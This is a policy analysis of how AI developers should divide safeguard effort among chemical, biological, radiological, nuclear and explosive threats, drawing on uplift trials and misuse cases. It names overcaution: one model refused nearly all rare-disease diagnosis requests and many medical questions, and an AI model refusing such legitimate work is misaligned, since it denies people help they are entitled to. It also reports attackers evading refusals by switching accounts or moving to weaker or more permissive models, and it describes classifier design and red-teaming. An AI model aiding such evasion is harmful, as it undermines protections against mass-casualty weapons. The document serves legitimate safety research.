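| One in a million | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 |

Most of these figures exceed the 10 expected deaths from the chemical or explosive attack, often by a factor of hundreds or thousands. But the lower-quartile forecast, combined with the smallest epidemic that counts, gives five expected deaths a year, and neither assumption is absurd. A sceptic could therefore reverse the ranking by showing that a biological attack is very unlikely and that health authorities would contain the epidemic fairly early.

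### Where the next unit of effort should go

Expected harm measures the size of a problem, but a safety team needs to know how much its next week of work would reduce that harm. The usual rule in economics is to spend each additional week where it would prevent the most harm, until the returns are equal. Under this rule, a category gets no work if its first week would prevent less harm than the last week spent elsewhere.

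Saeri and colleagues cite a simpler principle from ISO 31000, an international risk management standard. They describe the principle as allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. In the illustrative example, that would mean spending 5,000 hours on pathogens for every hour on chemical and explosive weapons. The marginal rule can lead to a very different split, because the most useful work usually gets done first and later work adds less.

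Suppose the team has ten weeks. Its first week on pathogens prevents 500 expected deaths a year, and each further week prevents half as many as the one before. Its first week on chemical and explosive weapons prevents two. The eighth week on pathogens would still prevent about four, but a ninth would prevent slightly less than two, so the team should spend a week on the other weapons first. It should then return to pathogens for the last week, because a second week on the other weapons would prevent only one. The team therefore spends nine weeks on pathogens and one on the other weapons, a ratio far below 5,000 to one. If returns fell more slowly, it would spend all ten on pathogens.

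Covering all CBRNe threats can be the better choice even for someone who counts only deaths, for example if a pathogen attack is far less likely than the forecasts suggest. Laboratory trials and better intelligence about attackers' intentions could help show that it is, but the absence of past attacks isn't enough on its own.

Another reason to work on other threats would be that further work can no longer reduce the pathogen risk. If attackers can download a capable model and remove its safeguards, an extra week spent improving refusals in a company's own chatbot may achieve almost nothing. Testing also reduces the risk only if the results change a safeguard or a decision about release. In the example, though, halving the other risk is better only if the same effort would cut the pathogen risk by less than one part in 10,000.

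The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. The superforecasters considered them the greater danger, but a chatbot developer can probably do little about most of the risk. A government choosing between arms control and AI safeguards could reasonably rank the threats differently from a company choosing between two tests.

Covering more threats is also better where the added protection takes little work. If a team can add explosives to an existing safeguard in an afternoon, the change needs to prevent only a fraction of an expected death to justify the time. How much work it takes to add a category to a classifier is a practical question, as is whether attackers would switch weapons, which would reduce the benefit of blocking any one of them.

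### When the probabilities are guesses

Many people are uneasy about multiplying a guess by ten million. Righetti notes that terrorism specialists have long disputed whether numerical risk assessment is appropriate at all. Two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached very different conclusions. The risk scholars Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach, which combines numbers with a qualitative account of the threat.

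Any division of a budget reflects some view of the probabilities, even if nobody puts a number on them. The break-even point makes that view easier to examine. Suppose someone thinks the 0.5% estimate is probably wrong and that the true chance is close to zero. The pathogen would still account for more expected deaths unless this person gave the 0.5% estimate less than a one-in-5,000 chance of being right. Few people could justify that much confidence about an event that has never happened.

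But anyone can describe a disaster that would kill billions and ask others to assign it some small probability. If teams always prioritized the scenario with the largest product of probability and deaths, their budgets would go to those with the highest imagined death tolls and the weakest evidence. A team needs some reason to treat a scenario as a serious possibility before multiplying. Contagious diseases meet that standard, because natural pandemics have killed millions and, according to 80,000 Hours, scientists have recreated dangerous viruses. There is less evidence that a chatbot would make a deliberate release much more likely.

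Two options with the same expected savings can also differ greatly in how likely they are to save anyone. In the example, suppose a company can either halve the chemical and explosive risk or cut the pathogen risk by 0.01% of its value. Over a century, the work on chemical and explosive weapons would prevent about ten attacks and save about 500 lives. The work on pathogens would have roughly a one-in-20,000 chance of preventing an attack, but if it did, it would save 10 million lives. Both options save about 500 lives on average, but a person who wants to be reasonably sure of saving someone will choose the work on chemical and explosive weapons, even after calculating the averages correctly.

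That person still couldn't easily check whether the work had succeeded. Halving a 20% annual risk would reduce the expected number of attacks over 20 years from four to two, and chance alone could produce either number. So they can be more certain of having some effect over a long period, but not of measuring it soon.

Counting only deaths also leaves out other harm. In Binder's figures, CBRN attacks injured more than ten people for every one they killed, and the Tokyo attack hurt and frightened far more people than it killed. Including injuries would raise the importance of chemical weapons, but it probably wouldn't close a gap of several thousand to one, since a pandemic also leaves many survivors ill and disrupts entire economies. Including injuries could matter a great deal if the gap were only ten to one, as some combinations of forecasts imply.

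Expected deaths are most useful for ranking threats when the figure for one threat is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the figure for another. They are much less reliable for deciding whether pathogens should get 70% or 90% of a budget, because that decision depends on marginal returns, which nobody has measured.

### Giving extinction extra weight

Some people give extinction more weight than its death toll alone would justify, usually on longtermist grounds. The extra weight makes little difference in the illustrative comparison, because the pathogen already accounts for nearly all the expected harm. It matters more to someone who thinks a pathogen attack is extremely unlikely.

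Suppose that one pathogen attack in 1,000 would cause extinction, killing eight billion people. That possibility adds eight million expected deaths to each attack and lowers the break-even probability from one in a million a year to about one in 1.8 million. If extinction counts 100 times as much because it would also prevent future generations from existing, the break-even probability falls to about one in 81 million. Evidence that attacks are rare is then very unlikely to change the ranking. The main questions become whether extinction is possible at all and whether the extra weight is justified.

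The extra weight also makes the least certain forecasts the most important. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.01%, which would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. The biological experts put it at 1%, which would mean about a million. A funder who multiplies these figures by 100 to account for future generations relies heavily on the judgement of either 73 superforecasters or seven experts.

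Longtermism also changes priorities within biology. Longtermists worry mostly about diseases much worse than influenza, so they would favour tests for AI abilities that could lead to such diseases, even if attacks with them are less likely than attacks with milder ones.

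## What AI adds in each weapon category

A weapon can be extremely dangerous without AI making it any easier to obtain. To decide where safeguards on AI models would prevent the most harm, a developer has to know both how dangerous each kind of weapon is and how much AI helps people obtain it, which is called uplift. Researchers have studied uplift in most depth for biological weapons. They have published much less on chemical weapons and very little on nuclear and radiological ones. There are few tests for explosives, but there is a growing record of people using AI for help with them.

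### A laboratory trial with novices

The most informative study so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured their capabilities rather than how well their safeguards worked.

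Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

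So few people succeeded that this result can't rule out a useful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. At the 6.6% rate they saw, a model that doubled the odds of success would have raised the rate to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that size.

Several secondary results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

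The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely for people and models like these. Specialists and superforecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the results surprised many experts.

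Records of how participants used the models suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group first requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show hand movements that are hard to describe in words.

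The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. In other ways it may understate the danger, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

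### Why written plans point the other way

Anthropic's 2025 planning trials had a more worrying result. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Those with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer errors that would have ruined the plan. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that each group had eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In groups that small, one or two very able people can noticeably shift the average.

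The earlier planning studies by RAND and OpenAI found no significant benefit, but they used older models, which may explain why Anthropic's planning result differs from theirs. Better models can't explain why Anthropic's result differs from the laboratory result, because the laboratory trial also included Claude 4 models.

A more likely reason is that the two kinds of trial measure different obstacles. A model produces text, and participants in a planning trial only have to hand in text. The grader can give credit for nine sound steps out of ten. In a laboratory, one contaminated dish can ruin the work of the other nine steps, and a participant who doesn't recognise the contamination can't ask the model about it. The planning trials show that a model can supply much of the knowledge a novice lacks. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that novices also lack other things, and that mid-2025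 models did not provide them.

An experienced biologist already has the practical skills and is better able to notice a wrong answer, so help with planning could be more useful to them than to the novices in either trial. No published trial appears to have measured this in a laboratory.

Tests of the models alone have a similar limitation. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop, consists of difficult questions about laboratory virology, many with images. Specialists answering questions in their own field averaged 22.1%. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 59% for Claude Opus 5, up from 47% for Opus 4.8. However, an expert wrote each question and included the details that matter, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask. A model that scores 59% also still gets about four questions in ten wrong.

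The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that models outperform experts on written tests. The best ones beat its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%, and were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies also showed that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' less alarming result, because novices can also succeed without a model. In the Massachusetts trial, more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully.

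More laboratory trials would help settle the question, but they are slow. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had only eight participants. In another pilot, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, employees with no laboratory experience attempted a basic genetic-engineering task with either a reasoning model or the internet alone. The resulting paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. A developer may release several models in that time.

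### Newer models and fewer tests with people

The strongest models of 2026 score higher than those in the Massachusetts trial, but there is less evidence about what people can do with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It also says that the effect on real risk is still substantially uncertain, because attackers need materials and uplift studies are difficult.

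Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, relies entirely on automated tests for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic reports scores of 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks and considers any score above 0.80 notable. In another test, the model analysed unpublished data on RNA sequences and designed new ones. It did better than three-quarters of the 57 human specialists who took the same test. Anthropic calls this kind of test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biological sequences.

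Anthropic ran no uplift trials on Opus 5 and held no expert red-teaming sessions, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable in this area than Claude Mythos 5, which it had assessed a month earlier. This saves scarce specialists' time, but makes confidence in Opus 5 depend on how well Anthropic understood Mythos 5.

That understanding was uncertain. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

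*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted by outside reviewers on the forum LessWrong, urges Anthropic to gather better evidence by running more tests with people, developing new tests with third parties and commissioning independent risk assessments. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for novel weapons dated from May 2026.

These documents also show Anthropic's concern shifting toward well-funded teams. The 2025 trials tested whether AI could turn a novice into a threat. The 2026 cards give more attention to whether AI could replace rare experts in a well-funded team, which a trial of undergraduates can't test.

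### Chemistry has question sets but few deeper tests

The AI Security Institute is one of the few bodies to publish separate results for chemistry. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. The institute reports that models have since gone far beyond doctoral-level expertise in biology, "with chemistry fast catching up". It also tests whether models can write workable experimental protocols in both fields. These tests cover ordinary laboratory science, so a high score is evidence of general competence but only weak evidence of whether a model would help someone make and release a nerve agent.

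In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic states that it did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. It monitors for chemical risks and blocks the most dangerous chemical-weapons content that has no legitimate use. The card's two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, cover both chemical and biological weapons, but the five automated tests it lists are all biological.

Meta did much the same in May 2026 when it assessed Code World Model, a programming model that anyone can download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a section on chemical and biological risks, but describes its two areas of testing as "capability domains in biology". Only one of the ten tests in its overview has chemistry in its name. Meta compared the model with three other downloadable models, found that it did no better, and concluded that releasing it would add little risk. That may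 well be right for a fairly small programming model, but the report has very little direct evidence about chemical weapons to support it.

*GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, OpenAI's system card for a model specialised in the life sciences, also gives one rating for biology and chemistry combined, placing the model at the company's "High" level. A reader can't tell from this rating how dangerous the model's chemistry would be on its own.

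If the AI Security Institute is right that chemistry is catching up, the newsletter osint4cbrne's warning about alarms based on biological scores is more urgent. The documents also support part of Hersman and Nelson's complaint that companies publish little about chemical attacks, but they don't show that chemical uplift is large.

### Nuclear and radiological tests run into secrecy

In 2024, OpenAI had nine specialists test whether its o1 model could help develop nuclear and radiological weapons. The company concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help. But it used only unclassified information and worked without the US government, so it could not check the model's answers against the most important classified information. The result is now two years and several model generations old, so it is mainly of historical interest.

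The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, can make that comparison and has since tested Anthropic's models. It gives the company only general findings, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. The effect is visible in the contents page of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where chemical, radiological and nuclear risks share a single page, while biology takes up at least six and includes a trial with human participants.

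For nuclear weapons, the public can be fairly confident that AI adds little, even without seeing the results of the agency's secret tests, because advice alone doesn't get anyone past the controls on materials. That reasoning doesn't apply to a state that already has the material, and the secret tests may be the only ones able to show what AI would add to such a state's programme. There is also less reason for confidence about radiological weapons, because their materials are more widespread. Companies usually assess nuclear and radiological risks together, so it is hard to learn anything about radiological risk from what they publish.

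### Explosives have the clearest record of use

Two bombings in the United States in 2025 involved AI. On 1 January a soldier shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. In May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. Neither case shows that the attacker would have failed without AI.

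The most detailed evidence comes from a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, people from both main factions described using AI to improve explosive devices, identify captured equipment, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough.

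Former members described special units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions, put questions to the models and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists came to the camps to train selected leaders, and one session drew 30 to 50 people. When a model refused a request, trained users could often get round the refusal or move to another account. Such a group is a harder test for a safeguard than a single frustrated user, because its members could share whatever worked.

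The study does not measure uplift, because Juelich did not compare units that had AI with units that did not. HSToday notes that Juelich does not claim AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and they may credit AI with improvements that came from experience or from the foreign trainers. Still, the two factions are rivals that received their training through different contacts, and their accounts broadly agree, so the finding that AI had become a routine tool is hard to dismiss.

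The study also provides little information about the newest models. Juelich conducted the interviews in 2025 and 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but the training sessions that former members of one faction described took place between 2023 and 2025. Some interviewees said they were open to weapons that cause mass casualties, but the group's known use of AI has remained conventional.

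Evidence about other groups is thinner. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that researchers believe an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali used AI to help modify drones. It also describes supporters of extremist groups who share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts this kind of gradual, opportunistic adoption, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

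GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* distinguishes between AI making bomb plotters more skilled and AI making them harder to detect, for example because they no longer need to contact other people for advice. A test of a model's chemistry knowledge would miss the second effect. Police might notice it only when they discover fewer plots in time.

Armed groups and states also use AI to develop conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's threat report for September, describes six such cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The users in these cases already had expertise and hardware, and used Claude mainly to save engineering labour. Their projects differ considerably from making a homemade bomb,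 but Anthropic says it has recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

### Five biological cases from Anthropic's records

The same threat report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It withholds the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, and says it is not claiming that they intended harm.

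The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was planned for a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days, and the platform began sending biological requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude later helped edit reports on the research.

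In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. This case comes closest to involving a pandemic pathogen, because the virus kills about half of the people known to have caught it, though it does not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with analysing data and designing studies.

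The third case involved orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. A customer of another reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. It proposed weakening a virus by removing a gene that disables part of the immune system, and the classifiers did not block it because of that aim. Knowing which genes disable immune defenses could also help someone trying to preserve or strengthen that effect.

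The last two cases concerned toxins and venoms. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, with painkillers as a stated goal. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins they were. Anthropic built its classifiers to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the classifiers let most of this work through, as intended.

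The five cases do not show that anyone was building a weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. A vaccine laboratory might do some of the same experiments. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says the five cases are evidence that such states are doing significant dual-use research, but not evidence of an imminent threat.

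The cases weaken the assumption that the typical dangerous user is a novice. All five involved working scientists, and several had links to state programmes or laboratories. This fits Lentzos's concern about organisations that already have expertise better than it fits concern about lone attackers. The cases are also evidence about a group that no published uplift trial has studied in the laboratory.

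### Where misuse appears and where testing goes deepest

Confirmed misuse of AI is most common in the weapon category where a single attack usually does the least harm, while testing has been most thorough in the category where an attack could do the most.

| Category | Deepest published test of AI's help | Recorded misuse or suspicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices (Hong and colleagues) | Five research cases of unclear purpose (Anthropic) |
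| Chemical | Expert-level questions and protocol writing (AI Security Institute) | No case in Anthropic's September 2026 report |
| Nuclear and radiological | Probing of o1 by nine specialists, without classified information | No case in Anthropic's September 2026 report |
| Explosive | No comparable trial | Two US bombings in 2025; accounts by former Boko Haram members |

The last column shows which attackers are using AI but doesn't measure uplift. Explosives are by far the most common terrorist weapon, so they would dominate the record even if AI were no use to bombers. Suppose that 100 groups plan attacks, 95 with bombs and five with chemicals, and that one in five of each consults a chatbot. The record would then show 19 bomb plots involving AI and one chemical plot, whether or not the chatbot's answers helped anyone.

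Which cases become known also depends on who is looking. Anthropic found the chikungunya case because it runs a classifier for dangerous biology, and learned about the others from its own users' accounts. Its September report is organised around seven kinds of misuse, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but has no separate heading for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the absence of a chemical case doesn't mean nobody asked Claude about chemical weapons.

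The amount of testing isn't a measure of danger either. Developers test biology most because they consider a biological attack the worst outcome, as Anthropic has explained. The best of those tests found no significant benefit from AI on its main outcome. Biology therefore has the most evidence of high capability, but also the best evidence that high scores may not carry over to the laboratory. The same could be true of chemistry, or a model's advice could be more useful there, and nobody outside the companies has the data to tell.

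Lack of study explains more of the missing evidence in some categories than in others. In chemistry it probably explains a large part. A trial could use a harmless compound that is about as hard to make as a dangerous one, just as Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus. The main obstacles would be money, supervision and choosing a suitable compound. For explosives, investigators could ask in every bombing case whether the attacker used AI, what it supplied and whether the same information was easy to find elsewhere. That would be cheaper than a trial and would cover real attackers instead of student volunteers.

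More public study would help less for nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes some of the uncertainty about chemical and biological weapons to secrecy requirements and bans on testing, and secrecy is a greater obstacle for nuclear weapons. But the lack of recorded nuclear misuse is also what we would expect if controls on nuclear material are working. A company without classified knowledge can do little to improve on that evidence by itself, so it may help most by giving government specialists early access to its models.

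## Whether protection against pandemics protects against the rest

A developer that concentrates on pathogens may also get some protection against other weapons, and the more it gets, the weaker the case for separate work on each category. A virology test may also indicate a model's skill in chemistry, a classifier built for viruses may also work for nerve agents, and staff who look for biological plots may notice a bomb-maker. But if a safeguard stops someone from making a virus, that person may switch to a different weapon.

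### Biology tests as a stand-in

Developers have some reason to treat a high biology score as a warning about CBRN risks in general, because new models usually improve in all the sciences at once. OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a single rating. Amazon has relied heavily on biology in tests that it labels CBRN. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports results on four question sets, including one about biological research and one about laboratory protocols. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses the Virology Capabilities Test, two question sets about laboratory protocols, and one about images of chemical structures.

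Biology scores can give a false sense of safety about chemistry even when the two rise together. Suppose three successive models score 50, 60 and 70 in biology and 40, 60 and 80 in chemistry, and a developer strengthens its safeguards when a score reaches 75. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but the third model passes the threshold only in chemistry, so a developer that checks only biology would not strengthen its safeguards.

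The best-known early test to cover several fields was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, from 2024. It had 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and nearly 2,000 on cybersecurity, but none on nuclear, radiological or explosive weapons. GPT-4 answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly and 65% of the chemistry questions. The chemistry questions may have been harder, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4 was more dangerous in biology. Scale AI's FORTRESS, released in 2025, includes all five CBRNe categories, but it tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how much the model could help with them.

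The best comparison so far is a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). More than 500 non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. One group used only the internet, another had an AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

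Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the model produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met this standard.

| Scenario | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Graders' cautious estimate of successful delivery | Material uplift |
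|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields, so a developer that tested only biology would have missed the radiological result. Gupta and colleagues conclude that each field needs its own evaluation. Their study also suggests that a simple test in each field may not be enough. In all four, the share of plans with expert-level instruction exceeded the study's 10% warning line, and it was slightly higher for chemical weapons than for radiological ones. Radiological weapons stood out only in the comparison with people who lacked the model and in the graders' estimates of whether the plans would succeed.

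The ranking itself is less certain. The study tested one unreleased model, and nobody carried out the plans. Different specialists graded each field, and biologists may be stricter than chemists. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling material rather than building a bomb. The study also left out explosives, so it can't show whether results in biology predict results there. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that a model with a low result in biology is safe in other fields.

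### The cost of one more category

A developer that already protects against biological misuse can build on that work for chemistry or explosives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes general methods and then their uses in biology. Most of these methods would also work against the misuse of AI for other weapons, but applying them would require knowledge of those weapons.

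| Safeguard or test | What a developer can reuse | What each new category needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Software and computing infrastructure | Rules, training examples and attempts to break it |
| Account monitoring | Records, investigators and links between accounts | Someone able to judge suspicious technical requests |
| Vetted access | Checks on identity, security and past conduct | A decision about which work needs an exemption |
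| Uplift trial | Study design, statistics and terrorism specialists | Suitable participants and technical graders |

The Amazon study used 32 terrorism and security specialists across all four fields and 46 technical experts, 11 or 12 per field. The nuclear and radiological experts were largely the same people. A developer that already tests its models on nuclear weapons could therefore add radiological weapons with few new graders, but it would need new graders to test chemistry.

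Computing power is probably the smallest part of the extra cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for CBRN content in two stages. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional computing cost at about 1%.

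In a month-long trial on real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The first generation, which Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Anthropic said the increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. The company now claims an 87% drop in refusals, but it measures the drop from the 0.38% figure in that small sample. Cunningham and colleagues also report a smaller fall between the two generations on production traffic, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

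These figures don't show how much compute a single category adds, but the design suggests that it is little. The larger classifier uses nearly all the compute needed for screening, so if adding explosives raised the share of traffic sent to it from 5.5% to 7%, the total would rise by about a quarter, from 1% of the model's compute to 1.3%.

The time people spend on testing is harder to save. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the new system, using eight CBRN questions as targets. A developer that extends its system to cover explosives has to write new questions and find people who can judge whether the answers would help a bomber. If the developer keeps the total hours fixed, each type of weapon gets less testing.

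A few users can also face a high rate of false blocks even when the overall rate is low. If chemists send 1% of all queries and receive all the false blocks, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of their queries. For explosives, the people affected might be mining engineers, demolition firms and fireworks makers.

Claude Fable 5 shows how large this burden can become when a developer chooses a broad filter. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Safeguards for all subjects, including cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates in medicine. Fable refused 17.4% of questions styled on the US medical licensing exam and 20% of questions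 about published research. It also refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to diagnose rare diseases, while two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of them.

Many of the refused questions had little to do with weapons. Most of the marks Fable lost on the licensing questions were for questions that all three other models answered correctly. But the results overstate the effect on ordinary users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's own apps automatically passed blocked questions to Opus 4.8, whereas outside testers who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they turned on that option.

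Anthropic accepted these errors to release the model sooner. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff later narrowed the filter over several weeks by rewriting the rules, consulting internal and external experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In the company's tests, the update reduced biology-related diversions by about 85%, though Fable still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. A developer can therefore cover a new category quickly with a broad filter that blocks much legitimate work, or spend weeks of experts' time on a narrower one.

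General-purpose filters offer little help with that work. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested an established toxic-language filter on matched biology requests with different levels of risk. On the two models where the comparison was possible, the filter did not distinguish between the levels. This is unsurprising, since the filter was built to detect abusive language, but it shows why a filter needs examples specific to each weapon. With better examples, a filter can be narrow. *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and found that stronger refusal of dangerous biology need not lead to more refusal of harmless biology.

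Amazon, for example, made a targeted addition after its study found radiological uplift. It added training data about the problem and updated its existing moderation system. Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded their thresholds. They don't give the cost of these changes or say how many legitimate questions about radiation the revised model refuses.

Anthropic's classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), but Anthropic has since extended them. By 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were using rules for all four CBRN categories. Work on pathogens therefore makes later safeguards easier to build, mainly by providing the software and a trained security team, but developers still need chemists or explosives specialists to decide what to block.

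### When a blocked attacker chooses another weapon

In a 1993 study, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined transnational terrorism between 1968 and 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Stronger defences at US embassies led to fewer sieges there but more assassinations. Enders and Sandler's explanation was that attackers tend to switch methods when one becomes harder, whereas a measure that makes every method harder, or takes away the attackers' resources, can reduce attacks overall.

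An AI safeguard against pathogens makes one method of attack harder, so whether it saves lives depends on what the attacker does next. Suppose that someone's attempt to make a virus has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which is an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. If a safeguard leads the person to build a bomb instead, and the bomb has an even chance of killing 20 people, the expected toll is ten. The switch reduces the expected toll by 990 deaths, even though the bomb is far more likely to kill someone.

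More generally, the expected number of deaths that a safeguard prevents for each attempt it blocks is

pD − sqB

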